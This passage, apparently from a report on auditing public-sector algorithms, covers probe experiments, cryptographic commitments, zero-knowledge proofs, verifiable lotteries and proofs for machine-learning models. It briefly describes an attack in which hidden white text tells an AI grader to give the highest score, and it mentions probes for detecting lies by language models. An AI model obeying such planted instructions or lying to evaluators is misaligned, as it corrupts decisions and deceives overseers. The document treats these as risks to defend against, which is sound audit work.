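The second task was to detect manipulated answers. For 1,500 models, the probes had to distinguish honest answers from answers that belonged to a different case. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they ranked a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

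Probes that saw only predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains traces of the case that actually went into the model. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did.

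Together, these gains bring the average score to only about 0.69 with access to every layer. A typical probe would therefore rank the honest answer as more suspicious than the dishonest one in nearly a third of pairs, although the best combinations of resources did better.

A third task was to detect lies by large language models. Access to one internal layer brought most of the benefit, but the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on.

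The first two tasks are far from a real government audit. The models had only five inputs, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model, and all their data were synthetic. Rotterdam's model was built from decision trees, which have no internal layers of this kind. Goyal and colleagues also knew the true answers, which they needed to train and score the probes. They acknowledge that their results do not represent every audit task and that better probes might achieve more with the same resources.

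The experiment also tested only one form of deep access. The probes used the internal values that accompanied an answer, not the model file. An auditor with the file can run the case herself and compare the result with the body's answer, so she can find a mismatch without a probe. She still has to establish that the file is the model the body uses.

### How much access is enough?

The new results support Casper and colleagues' warning that developers could adjust outputs to suit a test. In the experiment, internal values gave some sign of false answers, but predictions alone gave none. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' proof also supports this warning, but it suggests that auditors could find an independent record of the system's decisions instead of inspecting the model's internals.

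An auditor who wants to know how often a system flags different groups, and who can trust its answers, may learn more from another thousand cases than from the model's internal values. This qualifies Casper and colleagues' broader recommendation that closer scrutiny calls for deeper access. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, according to the audit's purpose. An agency that refuses to open its model could then offer more data instead, provided that data can substitute for access in that kind of audit.

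The experiment did not test Casper and colleagues' claims about training data, code and documents, which may be the most valuable part of deeper access to government systems. In Rotterdam, for example, the shortage of young people in the training data and the crude handling of caseworkers' comments were not visible in the model's outputs.

Access to code and data has limits too. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that code and data can expose a model edited after training, but that only a plan registered in advance can expose a self-serving choice among equally accurate models. An auditor who arrives after the agency has chosen its model can't obtain such a plan, even with access to all the agency's files.

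## How can cryptography prove that a rule was followed?

An agency can show an auditor one rule and use another, or change its rule once the auditor has left. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that agencies, as they make decisions, publish mathematical proofs that they have done neither. Anyone can check the proofs, which don't reveal the rule or anyone's data.

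The aim is procedural regularity, which means that the agency applies the same rule to everyone and fixes that rule before it knows whom it will be deciding about. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs must also be able to reproduce each decision, and no interested party may control any randomness involved.

Publishing everything would be simpler, but it could help tax cheats avoid detection and would expose the private data that many decisions depend on. Even if the rule were published, someone picked for a tax audit could still wonder whether an official had chosen them on a whim.

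### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the agency leaves on public display. It is *hiding*, because nobody can read the contents while it is sealed, and *binding*, because the agency can't swap them. To open it, the agency publishes the contents and a key, and anyone can check that they match the commitment.

Agencies can make commitments with a hash function, a public formula that scrambles a file of any length into a short number. One standard function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits. Suppose the invented city wants to commit to a threshold of 0.56. If it published only the hash of "0.56", outsiders could hash all 101 thresholds from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. The city therefore adds a random string of 256 bits:

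commitment = hash(threshold, random string)

Outsiders would now also have to guess the string, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The string also serves as the key. To cheat, the city would need two different thresholds, each with its own string, that produce the same hash. If the hash function has no weakness, finding them takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or more than ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

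The city can commit to a whole program or database in the same way. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments somewhere that reliably dates them, such as a newspaper or the US government's official journal.

But an agency could seal meaningless data in the envelope, or later refuse to open it. Observers would know that something was wrong, but not what. A court might then assume that the missing information was unfavorable to the agency, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

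### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an agency show a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. The proof is complete, which means an honest prover can always convince the checker of a true statement. It is also sound, which means a dishonest prover has almost no chance of proving a false one.

*The Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), a law article, explains the idea with a colouring puzzle, which is easiest to picture as a map. The goal is to colour the map with only three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, which is impossible for some maps. Anna has found a way to do this for a difficult map and wants to convince Ben that she has, without showing him the colouring.

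1. Anna swaps the three colours at random throughout her map, so that all the red countries might become blue. She puts each country's colour in its own sealed envelope.
2. Ben names two neighbouring countries.
3. Anna opens those two envelopes, and Ben checks that the colours differ.
4. They start again with a new swap and new envelopes.

If Anna has a valid colouring, she passes every round. If she doesn't, at least one pair of neighbours must be wrong. On a map with 100 borders, Ben has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking a wrong pair each time, so Anna's chance of passing 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Ben learns nothing about her colouring, because he sees only two different colours chosen at random in each round.

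This matters for government because computer scientists can turn a statement such as "this secret program, run on this secret data, gives this result" into a very large colouring puzzle. Modern proofs are much more compact, and the prover can publish a single short file instead of answering questions. However, proofs about machine-learning models need far more computation than proofs about simple rules.

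In the design by Kroll and colleagues, the agency publishes three commitments for each decision: A to the rule, B to the person's data and C to the result. A zero-knowledge proof then establishes that:

A contains a rule *f*, B contains data *x*, C contains a result *y*, and *f*(*x*) = *y*

If A is the same for every claimant, the agency used one rule for all of them. The agency can also give each claimant the keys to her own B and C, so she can check that the agency used the right details about her.

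### Fair random choices

Random selection is easy to abuse because any result could have come up by chance. An official could rerun a program until a friend wins, and a computer can try millions of draws in minutes. In one American case, a court convicted a lottery association's employee of installing software on the computer that controlled the draw, which helped him buy winning tickets. Physical draws can go wrong too. The 1969 lottery that chose Americans for military service by birthday favoured some months over others.

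Kroll and colleagues propose that the program calculate all its random choices from a single number, the seed, so that anyone with the seed can replay the draw. The agency then has to show only that it chose the seed fairly. Their co-author Edward Felten explains how in *Accountable Algorithms* (2012), a Princeton CITP blog post, using an imaginary airport that searches 5 per cent of passengers at random. Each morning the security agency picks a secret number, R, and publishes a commitment to it. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q. The day's key is R + Q, and a public formula turns the key and a passenger's name into "search" or "don't search". In the evening the agency reveals R, and passengers can repeat the calculation.

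Suppose the agency commits to R = 618 and the dice give Q = 905. The sum is 1,523, and its last three digits, 523, are the key. Every value of Q from 000 to 999 is equally likely, so every key is too, whatever R is. To get a key of 100, the agency would have had to commit to 195, but it made its choice before anyone rolled the dice. Passengers can't predict the key either, because they don't know R.

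Some readers of the post asked why passengers couldn't roll a die. Felten agreed that a die would work at an airport checkpoint, but he wanted a method that also worked for other kinds of decisions.

Any outside source of random numbers that people trust could serve as the dice in this scheme. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes new random numbers every few minutes. Some people distrust them because the National Security Agency very probably planted a weakness in an earlier standard from the same institute. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest combining several sources.

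### A visa lottery, step by step

The US Diversity Visa lottery offers up to 55,000 visas a year to people from countries with low immigration to the United States, according to *Green Card Update* (Rahman, 2026). A computer puts the applicants from each region in random order, and the State Department selects people from the top of each list.

Kroll and colleagues chose this lottery as their main example because people had reason to doubt it. Programming errors led the Department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people, and winners may face reprisals at home from those who see a visa as a reward for secretly helping the United States. The Department couldn't settle these doubts by publishing its program, because the program apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could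 repeat a draw. Publishing the list of applicants would expose those who want to keep their application private.

The proposed redesign is an outline without a full technical analysis. The version below simplifies it to one region, with a million entrants and 50,000 places. It also uses a hash tree, which Felten suggested for secret search lists.

1. Before registration opens, the agency publishes a commitment to its program.
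2. When registration closes, the agency commits to the list of entrants. It makes a commitment to each entry, hashes these in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single number remains, which it publishes. An entrant needs only 20 other hashes to check that her entry is on the list, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.
3. The agency picks a secret random number, R, and publishes a commitment to it.
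4. Outside organisations produce a second random number, Q, at a public ceremony.
5. The program adds R and Q to get the seed. From the seed and each entrant's identity number, it calculates a random-looking number for that entrant. The 50,000 entrants with the lowest numbers win.
6. Each entrant receives her result, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, list and seed produced it.

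R can stay secret even after the draw because the proof covers it, so outsiders who know that a neighbour applied can't calculate whether he won.

| Step | Cheating that it blocks | Cheating that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the program | Rewriting the program to suit particular entrants | Committing to a program that breaks the law |
| Commit to the list | Adding, removing or altering entrants after the draw | Putting invented entrants on the list from the start |
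| Commit to R | Choosing R to cancel out Q | Leaking R to the people who produce Q |
| Add Q | Steering the draw | Abandoning a draw because of who won |
| Calculate and prove the results | Using a different program, list or seed | Rejecting winners unfairly when officials later check their eligibility |

Step 2 doesn't prevent the agency from leaving people out before it commits to the list, but those people can find out by checking whether they are on it. If the agency omits 100 applicants and each has a 1 per cent chance of checking, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will notice. That person would need a signed receipt from the agency to prove that she had applied.

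Invented entrants are harder to detect. If the agency adds 1,000 of them to the million real ones, about 50 will win, and it can give those places to anyone it likes. Every proof will still be valid, because the program treats the false entries like the real ones. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to secure voting systems, which must also show that nobody has added extra ballots.

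An agency that dislikes the result could also claim a technical fault and hold another draw. Outsiders would see that it had abandoned the first draw, but an honest agency may also need to start again, as the errors in the 2012 lottery showed. Someone independent would have to decide whether the fault was real.

Cryptography also can't make a government hold a lottery. Hindustan Times' *US halts diversity immigrant visa issuance worldwide* (2026) reports that the State Department had suspended all diversity visas by early September 2026. It had also failed to open registration for the 2027 lottery. A court ordered it to do so in October, but an appeals court put that order on hold, and an immigration lawyer from Russia filed a new lawsuit on 1 November, as Rahman reports.

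### Searches and surveillance in secret

The rules of the visa lottery are public, but Felten also considered an airport that searches everyone on a secret list and a random 5 per cent of other passengers. According to Princeton CITP, the agency could prove to a passenger that it had selected her correctly without revealing whether she was on the list or had been picked at random.

A zero-knowledge proof can't hide what people can work out from the decision itself. If one passenger in 1,000 is on the list, someone the agency searches has only about a 2 per cent chance of being on it. But a passenger who isn't searched knows for certain that she isn't on the list.

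*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applied similar tools to surveillance in the United States, where investigators can use a judge's order to obtain a person's data from a technology company. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Courts often seal these orders and forbid the company from telling the user. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget to unseal them, and that neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance takes place.

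Under the proposal, everyone involved posts to a public ledger, a record that people can add to but not edit. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date when the seal expires. The investigators post a commitment to their request, with a proof that it names the same account as the judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, investigators can prove that the request matches one of a large group of orders without revealing which.

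Such a ledger could have helped in a 2016 case in which authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. The prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof for the surveillance requests, because no judge would have posted a matching order.

The design also lets judges publish totals without revealing their own figures. Suppose a judge has issued 17 orders. She splits this number into three random-looking parts, such as 402, 881 and 734. These add up to 2,017, but only the last three digits count. She sends each part to a different court. Any two of the parts reveal nothing about her figure, but if every judge does this, the courts can add up all the parts to get the national total. The actual design uses 12 parts, one for each regional appeals court, and keeps each judge's figure secret as long as at least one of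 those courts is honest and secure.

Frankle and colleagues built working versions of the proofs and the joint calculations, and timed them:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Time to create a proof | From a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Time to check that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Time to check that a request matches one of 1,000 orders | Up to 338 milliseconds |
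| Data needed to create all the types of proof | About 1 gigabyte |
| Time to add up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

Creating a proof adds little to the hours or days that a surveillance request already takes. But these were laboratory tests on a single computer, which simulated all the judges and used invented figures. The last result also excludes the time judges would need to send their parts to the appeals courts. Counting how many judges exceeded a certain number of orders was much slower, taking tens of minutes in the larger tests.

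The proofs also covered less than the full design. They could show that two commitments had the same contents, such as an email address, but not that a request met every legal requirement. The committed texts were at most 1,232 bytes long, or about 200 words.

Cryptography can't force people to record what they did. An investigator who sends a company something different from the committed request risks the company telling the judge. But if the investigator and the company collude, they can post nothing, or post a false but consistent story. Frankle and colleagues leave such cases to the courts, which could check the ledger when prosecutors present the data as evidence, though that wouldn't help someone whose data never reached a trial.

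Setting up this type of proof also requires random numbers that somebody must then destroy, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court and other respected institutions carry out the setup together, so that a forger would need all of them to cooperate.

### Rules that the public may not read

In the surveillance design, the public can at least read the law. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, considered what to do when the law is secret, as can happen in national security. Their main example is the court that meets in private to oversee American foreign intelligence surveillance.

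In one scheme, an agency adds cryptographic commitments to its records to a public ledger and proves that the records comply with a rule, without revealing the records or the rule to the public. The agency can't backdate a record, and it remains accountable for any record it deletes. One variant would charge the agency a fee for breaking a rule, without revealing what the agency had done. The scheme can run on Ethereum, an existing public blockchain.

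Records like these may need to stay secret for decades, and computers will improve in that time. Goldwasser and Park therefore used commitments that hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. With a simple hash, secrecy depends on how many guesses an attacker can make.

No public body appears to have adopted any of these designs for its decisions. Judge Smith welcomed the surveillance system but spoke of a time "once this proof of concept becomes reality" (*MIT CSAIL's cryptographic system encourages transparency w/public log of data requests*, 2018). The measurements therefore show that computers can handle the work, but not how courts and agencies would manage keys or deal with faulty records and staff who forget to post.

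### Following an unjust rule perfectly

The main objection is that an agency can follow an unjust rule perfectly. The invented city could publish valid proofs for all 2,000 claimants, and innocent people in group B would still be more than twice as likely as those in group A to face an investigation. Goldwasser and Park begin with a similar point from Kafka, whose narrator is convinced that the nobles apply their secret laws scrupulously but still finds it "extremely painful" to live under laws he doesn't know.

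Kroll and colleagues argue that procedural regularity makes a proper review of a rule possible, though they accept that it doesn't make the rule good policy. Suppose that someone sues an agency for discrimination. Without a commitment, the agency could replace a discriminatory rule with a neutral one before the court asks to see it. A commitment lets the court check that the rule it receives is the one the agency used, and repeat any decision. A 2016 blog post about the work, *accountable algorithms*, describes regularity as the basis for investigating whether a system discriminates or breaks the law.

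Published commitments and proofs are a good answer to deceptive agencies. They would also help where an agency has lost control of its own algorithm. For the Dutch bodies that didn't know who had access to their algorithms, they would have revealed a secret change to the rule.

The same techniques can sometimes test the rule itself. An agency could prove that each person would have received the same result if the program had treated them as the opposite sex. The journalists in Rotterdam needed a copy of the model to run a similar test, but an agency could publish the proof and keep its model secret. A rule could pass this test and still disadvantage women indirectly. Comparing error rates would require reliable outcome data, and a cryptographic commitment only guarantees that records stay the same, not that they were accurate.

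Fixing the rule in advance also protects welfare claimants less than visa applicants. The State Department can commit to its program before anyone applies, but a city already knows most of the people on benefits. It could single out one person by writing a rule that adds points for a certain postcode, sex and month of birth. Kroll and colleagues warn about such rules. The proofs would still be valid, and the targeting would be discovered only if someone opened the commitment.

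Some legal rules are also impossible to write down fully in advance. Legislators often leave a law vague because they can't agree on the details or foresee every case, and courts settle its meaning later. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise programmers to build systems that courts can review, and not to expect a complete specification. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' announcement of a later talk by Kroll, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, adds that technology helps only when an organisation has good practices to support it.

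The reply to the objection therefore depends on somebody reviewing the rule. Claimants who check their own proofs can confirm that the agency followed its rule in their case, but they can't see whether the rule flags women or migrants more often, so they may never have a reason to complain. Unless a court or auditor has both the power to order the agency to open its commitments and a reason to do so, an unjust rule could stay secret for as long as the agency uses it.

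## Can machine-learning models be verified cryptographically, and at what cost?

The program for a visa lottery only has to add, hash and sort. A machine-learning model multiplies its inputs by thousands or even billions of stored numbers, and an agency that wants to prove the result has to account for every step. In the early 2020s, such a proof could take days even for a toy model. By late 2026, researchers could produce proofs for models far larger than those that cities use to score welfare claimants. The main obstacles now lie outside the computation, above all in the data.

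### From a model to a list of equations

A proof system checks equations between whole numbers, called constraints, so programmers first have to rewrite the model as a list of them. Suppose the invented city uses a logistic regression with two inputs, missed appointments and changes of address, whose weights are 0.12 and 0.05. The programmers multiply the weights by 100 to remove the decimals. For a claimant with three missed appointments and two changes of address, the constraints are:

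12 × 3 = *a*, 5 × 2 = *b*, *a* + *b* = *c*

The city proves that it knows numbers (36, 10 and 46) that satisfy all three, without showing them. The model then uses a curve to convert the sum into a probability. Multiplication and addition can't easily reproduce this curve, so the programmers publish a table of sums and matching probabilities, and the city proves that its pair, 46 and 61 per cent, is in the table.

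Division needs more care. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proves that *a* divided by *c* gives *b* with the constraint *a* = *b* × *c* + *r*, where the remainder *r* must be smaller than *c*. For 7 divided by 2, this is 7 = 3 × 2 + 1. But proof systems use numbers that wrap round at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. If they wrapped at 101, a dishonest city could claim that 7 divided by 2 is 54, because 54 × 2 is 108, which wraps round to 7. Programmers have to add a range check, which rules out answers as large as 54.

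Large models consist mostly of long sums of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called sumcheck, which lets someone check such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the checker sends a random number, the prover replies with a short formula, and the remaining problem halves. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

The checker's work therefore grows slowly, but the prover still has to go through every term. It also has to record every intermediate result, often as numbers of about 256 bits, whereas AI chips work with 8 or 16 bits. In one system that Xia and colleagues measured, the part of the proof that covers the model's weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of the text's length. The part for intermediate results grew from 6 to 55 seconds as the text grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

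### Three claims about a model

People often speak of "verifying a model" as if it were one task, but a proof can support quite different claims.

| Type of proof | Claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference proof | This committed model gave this output for this input | Whether the model is any good |
| Evaluation proof | This committed model has this accuracy or fairness on this dataset | Whether the dataset resembles the people the model will judge |
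| Training proof | This committed model is the result of training on this committed dataset | Whether the dataset was accurate and lawful |

An inference proof would let a claimant check that her score came from the same model as everyone else's. It wouldn't prove that the model is as sophisticated as the agency says. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the declared number of weights but chooses values that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, while the proof remains valid.

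An evaluation proof is closer to what an auditor wants, but it can mislead badly if the audited body knows the test data in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) produced a model that was over 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 per cent accurate on new data of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked perfectly. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly open to this sort of cheating. They recommend testing on fresh data independent of the model and its training.

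A training proof can show that the training met certain conditions. For example, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), one system proves that a decision tree was trained under a fairness constraint while keeping the tree and its data secret.

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) summarises an early system for logistic regression in which proving the training on a 4-gigabyte dataset took about 4,000 times as much work as the training itself.

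### An early system for complete audits

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues combined these proofs in a system called ZKAudit. The model's owner commits to the training data, uses public random numbers to fix the order of the training examples, and proves each step of the training. An outsider then sends a test, which can be any program that takes the data and the model's weights as input. The owner runs the test and returns the result with a proof. The outsider learns the result and the model's general structure, but not the weights or the data.

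Researchers tested cryptographic proofs of training on image classifiers and a small film recommender. For the main classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Rounding in the arithmetic barely reduced the models' accuracy. For example, a classifier of flower photographs was right 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.4 per cent after ordinary training.

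The audits themselves varied widely in price:

| Audit | Estimated computing cost |
|---|---|
| Where the recommender ranks a given film, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | $10.59 |
| Whether a training set contains copyrighted images, or how it divides by demographic group | $108 |
| How recommendations would change if the training had been different | $8,456 |

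The last audit cost the most because the owner had to prove the training twice. The $108 audit used the flower photographs, which have no demographic groups, so that figure shows only what the calculation cost. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare these costs with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. But the price of a financial audit also covers people who check whether the records are true, which ZKAudit doesn't attempt.

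### The results of 2025 and 2026

Most later work is about language models, which produce their answers one token at a time. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. An answer of 2,000 tokens needs 2,000 passes, so proving it would take 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that one pass took 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to check.

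*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this repetition by proving the whole answer at once. It proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, an old and small language model, and 86 for a version of Google's Gemma 3. In August 2026 a company called Attestable announced much higher speeds. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, noze's article on the launch, the company proves the answers of Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, at 53 tokens a second on a single processor, or 2,000 tokens in less than 40 seconds. Attestable had not named its proof system at the launch, so outsiders couldn't work out how hard a proof would be to forge.

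*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets an order of steps for evaluation proofs that prevents the cheating described above. The auditor first chooses what to measure, which can be a difference between two groups. The owner then commits to the model, and the auditor reveals the test texts only after that. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. This figure is the sum of separate timings, not the time taken to prove a complete evaluation.

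The largest model in this work is Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides its calculation into 163 parts. The prover commits to the values that pass between the parts, then proves the first part, the last part and three of the 161 in between, chosen at random. If one of those 161 is false, the audit has only a 3 in 161 chance of finding it, or about 2 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. The prover must not control the random choice, because on a small model it could make a new attempt every 12.5 milliseconds until the sample missed the false part. The system doesn't yet hide the model's weights, so its proofs are not zero-knowledge.

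Apart from the paper by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, these works mostly report machine time, not money. The last column below uses an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per machine, which is too low for the computer with 2 terabytes of memory that Lim and Yong used.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step on one image | 3.5 million | Up to 328 s | 0.01 s | Up to $0.18 |
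| zkLLM | One pass through a language model | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s | $0.22 |
| DeepProve | A 1,000-token answer | 270 million | About 12 minutes | 1 to 3.7 s | $0.39 |
| Attestable | A 1,000-token answer | 31 billion | About 19 s | 0.2 to 0.6 s | $0.01 |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on a 512-token text | 13 billion | 131 s | Under 0.5 s | $0.07 |
| Seal, Then Sample | 5 of 163 parts of one calculation | 70 billion | 1,259 s | 46 s | $0.70 |

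The times in the table leave out preparation, such as committing to the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, this took Liang and colleagues around half an hour, but the owner has to do it only once. A real evaluation also needs many texts. A thousand texts at 131 seconds each would take about 36 hours and cost about $73.

### How large are the models that governments use?

Rotterdam's model had 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each, so scoring one person took at most 4,500 answers. Amsterdam's Smart Check adds up contributions from 15 inputs, so a proof of one score should need little more than 15 table lookups and some addition. Both models are far smaller than a language model with 70 billion parameters, so size should not prevent a city from proving its scores. However, none of the systems above has been tried on a government's own model.

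Proving how a city trained such a model is harder, but possible. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, designed a training proof for XGBoost, a popular program that builds models of the same general type as Rotterdam's. Repeating the whole training inside a proof would be very slow, so Melissaris and colleagues start from the finished trees and check them:

1. They run every training case through every tree, to see where it ends up.
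2. They use these positions to recalculate the totals on which the training program based its choices.
3. They check that each question in each tree was the best available one, and that each value at the end of a branch follows from the totals.

Each tree can be checked separately, so several computers can share the work. The method requires a version of XGBoost that uses whole numbers. On data about breast cancer, loan defaults and forest types, its accuracy was within 1 per cent of the ordinary version's. For Rotterdam, such a proof would have shown that the model came from the city's 12,707 records, but not whether 52 young people were enough to learn from.

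Government chatbots often run on a commercial company's model, so the company, not the agency, would have to produce the proofs.

### Sharing the work of an evaluation

An auditor may not need a proof of every calculation if the audited body does most of the evaluation and she checks a small part of it. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) work out how small that part can be.

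Suppose the invented city says that its model is wrong about 10 per cent of claimants, and the auditor wants to know whether this is true to within one percentage point. Call this precision *g*, so *g* is 0.01. In the simplest version of the method:

1. The auditor draws about 1/*g*², or 10,000, random cases from the population and sends them to the city.
2. The city evaluates its model on all of them and returns the results.
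3. The auditor checks that the results average out close to 10 per cent.
4. She picks about 1/*g*, or 100, of the cases at random and evaluates the model on them herself.

To move the average by one point, the city would have to falsify at least 100 of the 10,000 results. Each of the auditor's checks would then have a 1 per cent chance of finding a false result, so 100 checks would expose the city 63 per cent of the time and 300 checks 95 per cent of the time. (The figures 1/*g*² and 1/*g* leave out constant factors, such as the 3 in 300 checks.) To halve *g*, the auditor would need four times as many cases but only twice as many checks.

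She has to draw the 10,000 cases because a smaller sample might differ from the population by more than one point through chance alone, even if every result were true. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of questioning can reduce the number of cases needed, unless the rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

The saving matters most when evaluation is expensive. An investigator has to examine a person's claim to find out whether a welfare model was right about them. The invented city can examine only 450 claims a year, which is too few for a precision of one point. For a precision of five points, the method needs around 400 investigations by the city and 20 by the auditor.

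But investigators may disagree about what counts as an error. If the city's investigators and the auditor's disagree on 2 per cent of cases, the method works only when *g* is more than twice that rate, or 4 percentage points. Just above this limit, the method saves less. At 5 points, the city would need to investigate around 10,000 claims instead of 400, and the auditor around 500 instead of 20.

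With artificial cases, the auditor can sample fewer cases as well as run fewer evaluations. If a public program generates the cases from random numbers, she can create only the ones she wants to check, about 100 instead of 10,000. But the result describes the artificial population, which may differ from the city's real claimants.

The method also assumes that the model doesn't change during the audit and that the auditor's own checks return true answers. If the city supplies those answers too, it can lie consistently. An inference proof for each answer would prevent this, and she would need only about 100.

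### Signed statements from secure hardware

Remote attestation avoids most of the computation these proofs require by relying on a chip. Some processors can set aside an area of memory that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies this to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them.

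1. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes that identify the approved model, scoring guide, instructions and software.
2. Ordinary software records a hash of each applicant's file and cleans the file. It removes hidden content, such as white text that tells the model to give the highest score, and logs anything suspicious.
3. The chip signs a hash of what is in the sealed area, together with a fresh number from the checker, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
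4. The model scores the cleaned text inside the sealed area.
5. Software in the sealed area signs a record with the time, the model's output, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and everything the model received.

An appeals board could use this record to confirm that the approved model scored the file the applicant sent, and that nobody changed the output afterwards. The record would not show whether the scoring guide was sensible, whether the model was biased, or how the human panel made its funding decision.

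The board has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the chip's built-in software, the service that checks the signatures and whoever keeps the list of approved hashes. The agency itself should not keep that list. According to noze, Nvidia does not intend its secure H100 processors to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and an audited body may well own the machine and so have physical access to it.

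The grant design's author, Kemal Bicakci, reports no prototype and no measurements, so its speed and its resistance to hidden instructions are unknown. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues did build a prototype of a similar idea. Their system, described in *Attestable Audits*, runs safety tests on AI models inside secure hardware, so that the auditor doesn't see the model and its owner doesn't see the test questions. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends secure hardware where people are willing to trust it, and sample checks for systems that handle a constant stream of cases. It reserves full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request where the auditor wants to trust only the cryptography.

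### Errors in the proofs themselves

A cryptographic proof shows only that a computation met the constraints its programmers wrote. Melissaris and colleagues found that earlier systems for proving training and inference had gaps that allowed a dishonest provider to cheat. Such gaps can arise because numbers in these systems wrap round after reaching a maximum, which makes it possible to claim that 7 divided by 2 is 54. If the programmers forget a range check, the system will accept the false result, and the proof will look the same as a valid one. Some earlier systems also revealed the shape of the secret decision trees.

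The constraints can also be too loose. Lim and Yong's system accepts a range of values at some steps, and they have not proved that every value in the range leads to the same answer. They also used test settings that would let whoever generated them forge proofs, so a real service would need a secure setup.

Even a valid proof may not cover the model an agency actually uses. Most of these systems prove the computations of a copy that uses whole numbers, while the original model uses decimals. When Lim and Yong first converted a small language model, the copy produced nonsense. After they corrected the conversion, it still chose the same next token as the original only about 85 per cent of the time. The proof would therefore apply to an agency's real decisions only if the agency used the copy to make them.

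### What a proof would have added in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, which the journalists had to trust. With a system like ZKAudit, the city could have published cryptographic commitments to its model, its threshold and its case records. It could then have returned each total with a proof that the journalists' test produced that total on the committed model and records.

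Proofs would have prevented the city from inventing a figure, making an arithmetical mistake or using different records for different tests. If the city had also committed to its split between training and test data, it could not have lost track of that split later. Privacy would still have been a problem, because a proof hides everything except the result, and a badly designed test could return the result for a single applicant. The city would therefore still have had to read each test before running it.

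The records are the weakest point. The city could have left out awkward cases or changed outcomes before committing to them, and every proof would have been valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against manipulated data. Three precautions would help:

- The city could commit to each record when a caseworker creates it, before anyone has planned an audit.
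- Applicants could check that their own case is on the committed list, as entrants could in the redesigned visa lottery.
- Another body could supply and sign some of the data, as the national statistics office might for people's origins.

None of these would make the outcomes correct. Amsterdam's records contained caseworkers' conclusions, and the city's own analysis found its caseworkers biased. An auditor would have to investigate some of the same people again to test those conclusions. The cases also included an unusually high share of problems, and a proof would have reproduced that imbalance exactly.

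The proof would also have covered only the model's computation, and Smart Check only chose which applicants to investigate. How an investigator treated an applicant, and whether she lost money, depended on human judgements, which the proof's constraints do not describe.

The pilot would have required new proofs based on its own cases. With only 15 inputs, the proofs would probably have taken little computing, but the outcomes would have existed only after investigators finished their work.

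## What does each instrument cost and expose?

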